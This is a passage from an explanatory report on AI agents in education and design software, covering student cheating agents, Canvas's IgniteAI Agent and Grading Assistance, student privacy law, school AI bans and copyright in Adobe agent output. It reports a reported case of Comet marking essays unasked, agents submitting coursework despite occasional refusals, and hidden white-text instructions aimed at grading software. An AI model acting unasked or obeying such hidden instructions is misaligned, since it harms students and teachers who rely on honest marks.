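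The university could instead agree with her in writing what her agent may do. Many universities already have similar arrangements for scribes, who write down a disabled student's exam answers but must not supply them. An agent needs the same limit, and she would have to trust it not to "improve" an answer she had dictated. A ban on all agents would be simpler for the university, but because of other students' misuse, she would lose help she needs.

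### What teachers, platforms and AI companies want

In October 2025, the Modern Language Association (MLA), the main US association for teachers of language and literature, issued a statement on agents asking for institutions to have "the ability and option to block agentic AI when needed". The MLA also warned of a loop in which AI sets an assignment, an agent completes it and AI marks the result. Kirschenbaum and Mills were on the task force that drafted the statement. In the MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025), Kirschenbaum urges teachers to join the committees that sign contracts with software companies. Mills accepts that students will still find ways to cheat, but thinks companies shouldn't make it easy and cheap.

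Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, finds the loop less alarming. He argues that it would isolate the human work in each step, because only that work would make one result different from another. This may be true of an expert using AI, but a beginner first has to learn enough to contribute something.

The MLA's 2026 statement on assessment warns that outsourcing feedback to AI undermines teachers' professional integrity (quoted in MLA, 2026). *The Making of….Statement on AI and Assessment* (MLA, 2026), written by the statement's drafters, explains that teachers face growing pressure, and even orders, to use technology for feedback. A university that bans students' agents will find the ban harder to defend if it uses software to mark students' essays.

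California's community colleges have a lot at stake, because 57% of their course offerings were fully online in 2023, according to Mills. California Virtual Campus, which supports their online teaching, describes its requests to Instructure in *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). It asked the company to provide tools to detect and block agents, publish its plans, and work with AI companies to restrict access to Canvas. A committee at one of the colleges, Foothill College (2025), had recommended a similar request a few days earlier. Meanwhile, the colleges were piloting network restrictions, stronger login checks and lockdown browsers, which limit what a student can do on a computer during a test.

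Instructure has been reluctant to promise that it will block agents. Mills reports that it marked Moh's request for a block "Will not consider", and it told The Verge that it would never be able to shut agents out completely. Replying to *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, a later request on its user forum, its staff recommended using lockdown browsers for important exams and setting assignments in which AI is less useful as a shortcut. The letter Paliwal reported in February 2026 was a firmer step, though letters work best against companies that openly advertise cheating. In July, Instructure chose Copyleaks as its recommended partner for detecting copied and AI-written text, according to Copyleaks' *AI Changed the Classroom Overnight* (2026). Such software may help with essays, but multiple-choice quizzes contain no prose for it to examine.

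Blackboard, a rival platform, has made a more specific request of AI companies. Its first response, *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity* (Gore and Burrett, 2025), linked the sudden concern about agents to products marketed to learners, such as Comet. By February 2026, the company was calling agents that replace learning unethical, while admitting that no platform can reliably detect one by itself (Blackboard, *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy*, 2026).

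Blackboard wants agents to use HTTP Message Signatures, a proposed standard under which an agent cryptographically signs every request it sends. A platform could then recognise the agent and inform the university, which would decide what to allow. Blackboard has promised to build the reporting tools if AI companies adopt this standard or a similar one. The proposal suits disabled students better than blocking all agents, because a university could approve one student's agent. But it needs the cooperation of every developer whose agents students use, including developers of open-source agents.

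In late 2025, the AI companies mostly left the problem to students and teachers. Perplexity's October advertisements showed students using Comet for homework and quizzes. Plagiarism Today's *Perplexity Drops the Academic Integrity Mask* (2025) criticised the advertisements as encouragement to cheat. When a video of Comet completing someone's homework appeared online, Perplexity's chief executive reposted it with the words "Absolutely don't do this." A spokesperson told The Verge that cheaters "only cheat themselves", but cheating also affects classmates and employers who rely on honest marks.

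OpenAI had given ChatGPT a study mode that doesn't give answers, and its head of education called good use of AI a shared responsibility. But OpenAI's agent could still write an essay and submit it in Canvas. Google, the most responsive of the three, paused a "homework help" shortcut in Chrome after teachers complained, although the image search behind it remained available.

### Comparing the remedies

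| Remedy | Cost | Evidence | Effect on honest students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking by the platform | High, because platforms and AI companies have to work together | Weak so far, since Instructure and Blackboard say they can't do it alone | Small, unless the block also stops assistive software |
| Refusal by the agent | Low for developers | Weak, since agents refused only occasionally in 2025 | Small, if the agent still explains material and helps with navigation |
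| Supervised or oral assessment | High in staff time, rooms and travel | Strong in principle, because a teacher sees the student work | Hard on students who can't travel or attend at fixed times |
| Redesigned tasks | Teachers' time on every course | Mostly reports from single courses | Often good, but some tasks take longer |

The easiest first step is for companies to make their agents refuse coursework. Mills suggests instructing agents not to complete work while logged in to student accounts. As of late 2025, some agents occasionally refused academic assignments, but Mills easily got OpenAI's Atlas browser to submit them anyway. The instructor who commented on her post objects that if the large companies' agents refuse, someone will sell one that doesn't, and Einstein, which is built on open-source software, supports that objection. Still, Mills is probably right that fewer students will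 cheat if it takes more effort than asking the browser they already use.

The University of Missouri System recommends paper tests for courses that meet in person. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course that replaced lectures with weekly closed-book tests, which students prepared for with the help of AI. Frequent tests create a lot of work, so AI agents drafted the study sheets and tests, other agents criticised the drafts, and the instructor checked everything before students saw it. This reduces the work of writing tests, but somebody still has to supervise them.

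Supervision is hardest on students who chose online courses because they couldn't come to campus. California Virtual Campus warns that a return to supervised or handwritten exams would disproportionately affect working adults and disabled students. David Hitchcock, a historian at Canterbury Christ Church University in England, told Times Higher Education that going back to such exams would damage trust between students and teachers. Kirschenbaum, however, reports that colleagues who removed devices from their in-person classes found students almost universally grateful.

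Oral assessment can work remotely. For smaller online courses, the University of Missouri System suggests that students record explanations of less than five minutes about how they did the work. Mills warns that AI can generate audio and video too, so a live conversation is safer. Ten-minute conversations with a class of 200 would take more than 33 hours. A teacher could limit the time needed by talking to each student only once a term, about one piece of work that the student didn't choose.

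Some instructors redesign tasks to make delegation less attractive. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes a course at the University of Washington Bothell that removed exams and relied on in-class exercises, reflective writing and a team project that students had to defend. The course had no AI policy in 2023, but by 2026 it required students to use AI. Students also endorsed rules for the instructor, who had to complete any AI-generated assignment himself before setting it. The account covers a single cohort and can't show that students learned more. In two of the three kinds of task, students do or explain their work in front of others, so much of the protection against delegation may come from supervision.

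A historian writing in *The AI Nuisance*, from the American Association of University Professors, calls ChatGPT a nuisance that professors can handle with a few adjustments. Mills is more doubtful about online courses. Hers includes process assignments, lets students choose their topics and asks them to draw on personal experience, but she thinks an agent could still complete much of it. Making assignments more interesting also won't engage students who never read them.

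It seems most practical for an online course to base much of the mark on a few live or supervised assessments, with a choice of times and places. Weekly quizzes could then count for little, which gives students less reason to have an agent do them and teachers less reason to investigate. Students who do good work all term but panic in exams would be worse off, so they need another way to show what they know, such as a conversation about their coursework.

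### Who is responsible, and what a misconduct finding needs

In practice, the student is held responsible. Mills calls it academic fraud to use an agent like Einstein, and a university can discipline a student for it. The only known consequences for Paliwal were angry emails, the letters and the loss of his website. Teachers have to enforce the rules, although they neither built the agent nor chose the platform. It would be fairer for a company that advertises quiz-taking to share the blame. A university that gives credit for unsupervised quizzes should also expect to change them.

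A misconduct finding requires a rule that the student could have known about. Many institutions may not have one. DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, reports that only three in ten schools have rules on using AI for homework. California Virtual Campus advises colleges to name AI agents and "digital impersonation" in their honesty policies and in each course's syllabus. A rule against "unauthorised help" is less clear, particularly where the teacher encourages students to use a chatbot.

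The university then has to show that an agent did work the student was supposed to do. Canvas's records can show that someone submitted a quiz from the student's account at 3.12 a.m., but not who chose the answers. EdTech Magazine's *What Can Higher Ed IT Do About the Agentic AI Cheating Crisis?* reports that no major learning platform can reliably distinguish students from agents acting for them. Even a signed request would prove only that an agent was present, since the biology student's agent would leave the same signature as one that answered every question.

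Unusual speed or a high score from a text detector can justify asking questions, but neither is enough for a finding of misconduct. Suppose a warning system flags 90% of submissions made by agents and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If agents made 50 of a course's 1,000 submissions, the system would flag 45 of them and 19 made by students, so about 30% of the flagged submissions would be false positives. A student who drafted her answers offline and pasted them in could easily be wrongly flagged.

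A teacher can get better evidence from the student by asking how she reached an answer, looking at her notes and drafts, or having her do a similar task under supervision. The student should see the evidence against her and have a chance to explain it, including any assistive software she uses. If she can't explain an essay she wrote last week, that counts against her, but nerves or a disability can also make someone answer badly. The University of Missouri System warns that paranoia threatens teaching at least as much as AI does. A teacher who has only a suspicion should offer the student another assessment rather than accuse her of misconduct.

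## Agents that schools and universities add to their learning platforms

Instructure has built an agent called IgniteAI Agent into its learning platform, Canvas, and opened it to instructors in March 2026, starting with the United States. Universities that tell students not to use agents in Canvas may therefore be giving one to their teachers. Only staff can use IgniteAI Agent, but it works with students' marks, deadlines and messages.

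### What the agent in Canvas can do

The agent carries out teachers' typed requests using more than 500 Canvas APIs, which let software read and change data on the platform, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes (2026-03-11)* (2026). In Instructure's *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*, an employee who also teaches calculus asks which of his students scored under 70% on an assignment. The agent finds them and writes a version of the assignment with more support, which only they receive. It then drafts a message telling them they have a chance to improve their grades. Each student gets the message under the teacher's name.

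The agent uses the teacher's own permissions, so it can't do anything in Canvas that she couldn't do herself. It can still read every course she has access to, including old ones.

Before changing anything, the agent shows the teacher a draft and where it will go, then waits for her to approve or reject it. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes (2026-03-23)* (2026) adds that a second warning appears if the change would overwrite existing content. In the demonstration, the agent builds a module for an eleven-section chapter, creates an assignment for each section and moves each assignment into the module. This would take 23 approvals if each step needed its own. The presenter admitted that this takes "a lot of babysitting" and said Instructure was working on a way to approve such a plan all at once. That could work better for due dates, since people seem to read plans more carefully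 than individual prompts, but it would be a bad way to approve messages to struggling students, which a teacher ought to read one at a time.

The agent doesn't mark work or change grades in the gradebook, according to Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do*. A separate Canvas feature, Grading Assistance, drafts marks.

| Task | What does it | What the teacher approves | What students see |
|---|---|---|---|
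| Create a page or assignment | The agent | The draft and its location | The page, with no automatic AI label |
| Change due dates | The agent | The new dates | The new dates |
| Write to students with low scores | The agent | The message | A message from their teacher |
| Draft marks and comments on essays | Grading Assistance | The ratings and comments | A result labelled "AI-Assisted" |

The agent can still read marks. Instructure reports that early users often ask it how many students in a course got As, Bs and Cs.

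Canvas keeps each user's chats with the agent, and it kept them for about two years when Instructure demonstrated the agent. But Instructure's *How do I view my conversation history in IgniteAI Agent?* explains that users can delete their own conversations. Unless the university has another copy, a teacher could delete the only record of why the agent wrote to some students and not others.

### Marking sixty essays

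The agent doesn't mark essays, but a lecturer can use Grading Assistance for that. Instructure released it to all its customers on 18 April 2026, switched off by default. It isn't really an agent, because it does one job when the lecturer clicks a button and then stops.

Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader?* explains how a teacher can have software draft her assessment of an essay. She opens the essay in SpeedGrader, Canvas's marking screen, and clicks "Auto-Evaluate". The software compares the essay with her rubric, which is her list of marking criteria, and fills in a rating and a comment for each criterion. She can change any of them before she submits the assessment. Instructure requires her to review everything first, but the steps it describes would let her submit the drafted assessment without reading the essay.

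The guide openly describes the software's limits. The software doesn't check facts, judge whether sources are credible or count words, so an essay that cites a historian who doesn't exist could still get full marks for evidence. It also has only limited defences against manipulation, and a student might try hiding a line of white text instructing it to give the essay the top mark. Because it assesses only what the rubric mentions, it may give no credit for a good argument that the lecturer didn't foresee.

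Marking all sixty essays by hand would take her twenty hours, at twenty minutes each. Checking each draft for two minutes would take two hours in total, but she can't read a long essay properly in two minutes. She may also trust the drafts too much, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did when a chatbot gave them wrong answers to easy questions.

One student gets a mark of 58 and a comment that she ignored economic causes, though she discussed them on her third page. Canvas labels the evaluation as AI-assisted, which gives her a reason to ask about it. The label doesn't show whether the lecturer rewrote every comment or accepted them all. She writes to the lecturer, who can reread the essay and correct the mark. If the lecturer refuses, she has to use the university's appeals procedure.

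Many universities hear appeals about procedure but not about a marker's academic judgement. If nobody read the essay, the student has a good procedural case, because nobody exercised judgement. This would be hard to prove, though, because Instructure's guide doesn't mention keeping the software's draft alongside the final version, and resetting an evaluation permanently erases the ratings and comments. A university that allows this kind of marking should keep both versions. It should also give a disputed essay to a second marker who hasn't seen the mark of 58, so that it doesn't influence the new mark.

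A lecturer is responsible for the marks she submits, but her university may have made it impossible for her to check them. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, warn that pressure to cut costs may push institutions towards full automation. They cite an earlier proposal that people's responsibilities should match their actual capacity for control. If a university cuts a lecturer's marking hours because it bought marking software, it should share the blame when she submits marks without reading the essays.

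### Why students' consent is weak

An administrator decides whether an institution uses Instructure's IgniteAI Agent. Teachers can opt out, according to the company's *IgniteAI Agent Now Available for Instructors in the U.S. and Latin America*. Students can't opt out, although the agent can read their marks.

Students may not know that their learning platform includes an agent. Most of Canvas's AI features are invisible to them, according to Ithaca College's *Canvas' IgniteAI Features and Nutrition Facts*. Instructure, which makes Canvas, doesn't make the agent label what it writes, because some institutions want labels on everything and others want to leave the decision to teachers. A student who finds out about the agent can hardly refuse it if her degree requires the course. An eight-year-old has even less choice, because the law requires him to attend school and he is too young to understand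 what he would be agreeing to.

An institution's budget can also affect whether an agent handles a student's marks, even though the student has no part in the purchase. Free access in the United States ended on 31 July 2026, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Canvas IgniteAI*, and Instructure now sells Canvas in three tiers. Stevens chose the basic tier, but the agent comes with the Canvas Next tier.

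US student privacy law doesn't usually let students veto the sharing of their records with a learning platform company. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a school generally needs written consent before it discloses records that identify a student. A parent gives this consent until the student turns 18 or enters higher education. But the school can share records without consent with a company that does work its own staff would otherwise do. The school must keep direct control over how the company uses the records, and the company may use them only for the agreed purpose. A university can normally meet these conditions through its contract with Instructure.

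FERPA also lets families inspect records and ask the school to correct errors. A student could use it to have a wrongly copied mark corrected, but not to argue that her essay deserved a higher one. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals can't sue to enforce the law, which leaves enforcement to the Department of Education. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a separate federal law, requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Regulators have let schools give this consent on parents' behalf when the data are used only for education.

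In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using students' data, but that basis need not be consent. Consent is valid only if a person is free to refuse, so a public school usually relies on its duty to provide education instead. The school must still tell students how it uses their data, have a proper contract with the supplier and assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high.

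The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, there must be safeguards, such as a way to have a person reconsider. A mark that decides whether someone graduates is probably serious enough, while a weekly quiz probably isn't. Having the lecturer click "Submit" may not take the university outside this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. (The EU AI Act has its own rules for software that evaluates students.)

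Asking each student for consent wouldn't solve much, because few would feel able to say no to the person marking their work. Giving students or parents a say before the institution buys the software would probably help more, as would letting any student choose, without giving a reason, to have a person mark their work. If a third of the class chose this, the university would save less time than it had hoped, but it would also learn that many students don't trust the software's marking.

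### A report that Comet began marking unasked

A teacher can also bring her own agent into Canvas by using an agentic browser. The University of Missouri System mentions a case in which Perplexity's Comet "is said to have" logged in and begun marking and writing feedback without being asked.

The evidence for this case is very thin. The university's guide describes it in one sentence, with no name, date or link, and doesn't mention what the user had asked for or whether any student received a mark. Mills's test of Comet doesn't confirm the case, because she used student mode.

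Even if the Comet story turns out to be wrong, something like it could happen. A teacher might ask an agent in her logged-in browser to "deal with my to-do list" and find that it has marked thirty essays. Instructure's rule against marking wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only to Instructure's own agent. The essays could also end up with a company that has no contract with the university, which would make it hard to rely on FERPA's exception. These risks are a good reason to keep unapproved agents out of staff accounts.

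### What is known about learning

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, reviewed research on generative AI in schools. In November, it found 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that this is about 3% of the 1,686 papers considered. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

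The March edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they could use AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. Tools that led students through the reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots that gave answers. Much of the research involved adults, or experiments as short as one 20-minute session, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects students over a school year.

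Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and tutoring tools. It suggests that students won't learn much from agents that do their coursework, since having a chatbot do the work seems to help less than having it explain. Much less of it applies to agents that teachers use to set assignments and write to the class. The closest finding is that teachers who planned lessons with AI spent less time planning, and their lessons were no worse. But a teacher can still change a weak lesson plan when she sees that the class is confused, whereas an agent's message reaches the student as soon as she approves it.

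Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of an agent like Instructure's in real classrooms. The agent's product manager says she heard from almost 100 early users, and its biggest fans called it "fabulous" and "quick". Their feedback is useful for improving the product, but it isn't evidence that anyone learned more.

Schools should be wary of confident summaries of research on AI in education. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pool earlier research on the subject. All 39 reached positive conclusions, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

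Limited use may be one reason there is so little research on AI inside learning platforms. No AI tool was among the 100 outside tools that universities most often connect to Canvas, according to an analysis by Instructure reported in *Higher Ed’s AI Integration Overhyped, New Data Shows* (Palmer, 2026). But this ranking doesn't count Canvas's own agent, or browser agents, which don't need the university to connect anything.

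Effects on agency are harder to measure than effects on test scores. Viberg and colleagues define human agency as the capacity to act intentionally, make informed choices and exert meaningful control. Their paper reports on a June 2025 workshop in Germany, not an experiment. The participants thought human oversight was necessary but not enough, partly because people can give up control without anyone taking it from them. A student does this when she submits AI work she hasn't examined, as does a teacher who uses an AI lesson plan uncritically.

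The paper also argues for automating feedback. A teacher could spend the time she saves helping students understand and use the feedback, which might increase students' agency more than having her check every comment. That is plausible, but it depends on the school leaving her that time. A school with a tight budget might give her a bigger class instead.

### The restrictions in New York City and Los Angeles

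The two largest US school districts restricted students' use of generative AI on 2 September 2026. New York City's one-year moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It exempts assistive technology, children learning English and career programmes such as computer science. Up to 50,000 high school students can try five approved tools under a teacher's supervision.

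The Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI for all students on devices it issues. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use it under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship, according to LAist.

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued that children need teachers and need to struggle with hard problems themselves. He said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for younger pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). He also wanted to keep technology companies from mining children's data. Los Angeles gave a vaguer reason. Its chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, told Dale (2026) that the technology was still emerging and that the district wanted to keep teaching and learning central to its decisions.

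Mamdani was mostly right about the evidence for American schools. Stanford's March review found no high-quality causal studies of US pupils, and the November one added only five. But a lack of evidence is also a reason to run trials, and New York's plan to monitor its high school pilots and publish a report is better than banning everything. Its announcement doesn't mention a comparison group, though, and without one the city may learn whether teachers like the tools but not whether students learn more with them.

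Some critics say the bans go too far. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, for example, cites a growing body of research on AI tutoring. Others want broader restrictions, including Haimson, who in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* had asked New York to pause AI products that mine student data as well as those that pupils use directly. The decision in Los Angeles surprised even school board members, though the chair of the board's AI committee largely agreed with it.

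Bans also face practical objections. According to Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), companies now build AI into so many classroom programs that removing it is very difficult. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York planned to switch off the AI features in 38 programs but hadn't named them eight days before term began, and that officials admitted they had little data on how much AI schools were using. Blocking agents on district devices also doesn't stop teenagers from using them to do homework on their own laptops.

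Neither ban is aimed at agents that only teachers use, such as Instructure's. New York's rules for staff are more relevant to those agents. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) describes a presentation leaked before the announcement. According to the presentation, the rules would bar teachers from using AI for grading or for deciding which pupils move up a year, but teachers could still plan lessons with it. Under such a rule, a New York teacher couldn't use software like Grading Assistance, but an agent could still help her write the assignment.

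The bans show that a district can refuse AI on behalf of families who can't refuse it themselves. Lincoln Restler, a New York council member, said he had received dozens of complaints the year before from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to an AI program. He said the school's parents, teachers and principal had all opposed the program, but some education officials kept pushing for it. Under the new policy, the city will turn off the AI in such programs, and schools will have to stop using any program whose AI can't be turned off.

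## Agents in creative software and the ownership of what they make

Adobe has added an agent to programs that many designers already pay for, much as Instructure did with Canvas. A designer can ignore the agent more easily than a pupil can ignore her school's software. But a designer who uses it may not own what it makes, at least in the United States, where copyright depends on how much of the creative work a person did.

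### What Adobe's agent does

Adobe makes the image editor Photoshop, the simpler design program Express, and Firefly, an online studio for making images, video and designs with AI. Its first assistants each worked inside one program. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Ushering in the new era of agentic creation with Firefly AI Assistant*, Adobe launched a public test version of its assistant in Express at its 2025 conference and a private one in Photoshop. It opened the Photoshop assistant to the public on the web and phones in March 2026, as it announced in *Image editing just got smarter with AI in Photoshop and Firefly* (2026).

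Adobe expanded its plans in April with *Introducing Firefly AI Assistant* (2026). The user describes the result she wants, and the agent carries out the steps in whichever programs it needs, such as Photoshop, Express and Illustrator. By June, Adobe (2026) was rolling out the agent inside the professional programs themselves.

On 10 November, Adobe (2026) gave users more control over the agent, letting them set their brand colours and formats once, choose the AI model, and review the agent's plan before it starts. It also previewed "always-on" agents, which sort incoming files, check quality and prepare versions for different channels while the user is away. These agents act far more independently than one that edits a photo while its user watches. The Firefly assistant is still in beta, and Adobe doesn't appear to have published figures on how often it gets a job right.

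### A poster from a written brief

A volunteer who runs a jazz night at a village hall might ask Firefly AI Assistant for an A3 poster with a trumpet player in warm colours, the date, the price and space for a sponsor's logo. In Plan Mode, the agent first shows her the steps it plans to take, which might be to generate a picture, cut the player out of the background, set the text and make a square copy for social media. She can edit the plan, approve it or let the agent run on its own. Changing "generate a picture" to "use my drawing" takes a few seconds at this stage and may determine how much of the poster she owns.

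The agent then calls an image model to make the picture. The volunteer can pick the model or let the agent choose. Firefly offers models from Google, OpenAI and ByteDance as well as Adobe's own. The agent can use ordinary editing functions for much of the remaining work, such as resizing the poster and placing the text.

If the agent returned a single flat image, the volunteer would struggle to correct it. Photoshop's desktop assistant, also in beta, works on layers, which are like stacked transparent sheets. Hook (2026), in *Photoshop Desktop AI Assistant (Early Beta)*, says every change the assistant makes stays editable. She could retype the price or hide the logo without changing the trumpet player. The Photoshop guide that contains Adobe's *Edit images with AI Assistant* also covers undo, snapshots of earlier versions and a history log.

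Layers show her what the agent did but not why. If the generated trumpet has four valves instead of three, she can replace the picture or ask for another, but she can't find the decision that produced the extra valve. Photoshop also clears its list of undo steps when she closes the file, so she needs to save a copy before a big change. Layers, undo steps and saved copies can't correct 200 posters that the printer has already delivered with the wrong date.

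The agent may catch some mistakes itself. Digital Camera World's *AI can now handle the boring parts of photo and video editing* describes a demonstration in which the assistant checked a design for spelling and factual errors. The reviewer had tried the web version and found that the assistant sometimes behaved like "an overenthusiastic intern". An agent might notice that 12 March is not a Friday, but only the volunteer knows whether she booked the hall for that night.

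Adobe Research's *Do it for me, or show me how* describes a Photoshop assistant that can either make an edit or explain how to make it. Explaining the edit does more for user autonomy in the long run, because the volunteer could then make next month's poster without the agent. She may reasonably not want to learn if she makes only two posters a year.

### General agents connected to the same programs

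Users can work with Adobe's tools through other companies' AI instead of Adobe's own agent. By March 2026, Adobe was offering its tools inside ChatGPT, and its June announcement also named Claude and Gemini. In its second announcement of 10 November, Adobe (2026) previewed a deeper connection, in which an outside agent edits Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere or After Effects files on the user's computer. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI to other software. Adobe plans a private beta for early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Adobe Previews Local AI Agents for Four Creative Cloud Apps* (2026).

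Layers stay editable here too, so the user would lose little control over the file, though she would have less control over the agent's actions outside it. In Adobe's example, the agent fetches a brief from Google Docs, works on the project and shares the result with colleagues in Slack. Photoshop's undo command can't take back a Slack message, so an agent like this needs a confirmation step before it sends anything. The user also has to trust a second developer with whatever the agent reads.

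### How much a person has to contribute

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) applies this rule to generated work and concludes that prompts alone don't give users enough control over a current AI system's output to count as its authors. Users can own their creative changes to an output, and their creative selection or arrangement of material that includes AI output. They also keep their rights when they use AI to assist their creativity. The Office decides each case on its facts.

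Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes how the Office used a picture of a cat to test how closely an output follows a prompt. The prompt asked for a cat in glasses reading the Sunday paper but didn't specify its breed, pose or expression. The generator filled in all of these and added a human hand. Revising the prompt many times doesn't change the Office's view, because it regards each attempt as another roll of the dice.

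This reasoning fits an image generator better than it fits an agent. The Office argues partly that identical prompts can produce different pictures, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025). But if the volunteer tells an agent to move the headline two centimetres left and colour it red, ordinary software can carry out that instruction the same way every time. She has decided how the headline looks as fully as if she had used a mouse. If she instead says "make it feel warmer", the agent chooses the colours. The Office left open the possibility that prompts could one day give users enough control, and precise instructions to an editing agent may be the first to do so. No court appears to have decided whether they do.

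The courts have dealt with the opposite extreme, in which Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture with his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal because the law requires a human author (Dunning, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it (Jordan Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The case settles little for the volunteer, who would name herself as the author.

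Jason Allen's case is much closer to hers. In 2022 he used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He entered at least 624 prompts, picked his favourite result and edited it in Photoshop. The Office agreed that his edits contained some creative authorship, but it asked him to exclude the generated image from his claim, and he refused. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that he could probably have registered the picture if he had agreed, and that the Office has registered thousands of works made with AI.

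Allen compares using AI to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The comparison is partly sound, since a photographer owns her photograph even though she doesn't arrange every leaf on a tree. But she decides where to stand, what to include and when to press the shutter, and those decisions determine much of what the picture shows. Allen's prompts determined much less of his image, which is why he needed hundreds of attempts. The Copyright Office's position seems right for Midjourney as it worked in 2022, but less clearly right for tools that follow instructions closely.

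On 25 August 2025, Allen asked the court to rule in his favour without a trial, according to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*, and the Office made its own request in January 2026. The case was still pending in May 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) suggested that the ruling could provide guidance on what people can protect. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December.

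### Three versions of the poster

The volunteer's rights would vary with how she made the poster. These are probable results under the Office's current position.

| What she does | What she could claim | What others could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Types the brief and accepts the first result | Only original text she wrote herself | The picture and the layout |
| Chooses one of twenty generated pictures, repaints the background by hand and rearranges the poster | Her repainting and her arrangement | The generated trumpet player |
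| Draws the player and designs the layout, then has the agent clean up the lines and resize it | Her drawing and her layout | Anything the agent invented |

In the first version, she has little claim even to the wording, because names, dates and prices are facts, which copyright doesn't protect. In the second, choosing a favourite from twenty pictures wouldn't make her its author, as Allen found, but arranging several elements creatively could give her rights in the arrangement. The Office took this approach to the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, where, as Jordan Mills notes, it protected the text and the arrangement but not the generated images. TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* quotes a similar example from the Office's report, in which copyright covers a film with AI-generated backgrounds but not the backgrounds alone.

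The third version resembles *Rose Enigma*, which an artist made by feeding her own ink drawing into an image generator. The Copyright Alliance explains that the Copyright Office will register such an output if the person's own work is still visible in it. The registration covers only what she contributed.

These differences may not matter to a village hall, which loses nothing if another venue copies its picture of a trumpet player, but they matter a great deal to a designer who sells a company its logo. If an agent generated the logo from a prompt, the designer may have no copyright to sell, and copyright may not stop a competitor from using the same picture. Trademark law could still stop the competitor from confusing customers. The designer should tell the client which parts came from AI before the client pays.

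A rule that rewards work done by hand could be unfair to people who can't use their hands easily. The U.S. Copyright Office considered this argument and concluded that existing law already protects them when AI assists their own expression. It had registered a recording by the country singer Randy Travis, who lost much of his speech after a stroke and used AI to recreate his singing voice. By the same reasoning, a disabled designer who dictates every position and colour should have a good claim to copyright. Her claim would be weaker if she could give only general directions and had to leave the details to the agent.

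### Whether people feel that the work is theirs

People's sense of ownership also seems to rise with how much they contribute. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) had some people write short stories themselves and others write prompts of various lengths for a model. Those who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership, and their comments suggest that they had thought more about the plot. The increase in ownership levelled off once the prompt was about 75% to 100% as long as the story.

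Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, divided 54 people into three groups of 18 to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 16 of those who had worked unaided felt they fully owned their essay, compared with 9 of those who had used ChatGPT. Fifteen of the ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just submitted. The groups were small, and they wrote to a time limit on topics the researchers set, so people might feel differently about work they care about.

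For *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers and interviewed 15 writers to learn where in the writing process writers want control. Academics and others who mainly care about content wanted to own the planning, while creative writers cared more about putting ideas into words and revising them. If designers are like the creative writers, Plan Mode gives them control at a stage they would more readily give up. Editable layers would be more useful to them, because they could adjust the typeface and the light on the trumpet themselves.

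All three studies concern writing, so they are only indirect evidence about designers and agents. Adobe's survey of creators is closer to the subject. In the 2026 edition, 78% said that creative AI had accelerated the growth of their business or following, but this figure doesn't measure whether they felt the work was theirs. A designer can gain followers with posters that don't feel like her own. Adobe also has an obvious interest in the result.

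### A signed record of the agent's edits

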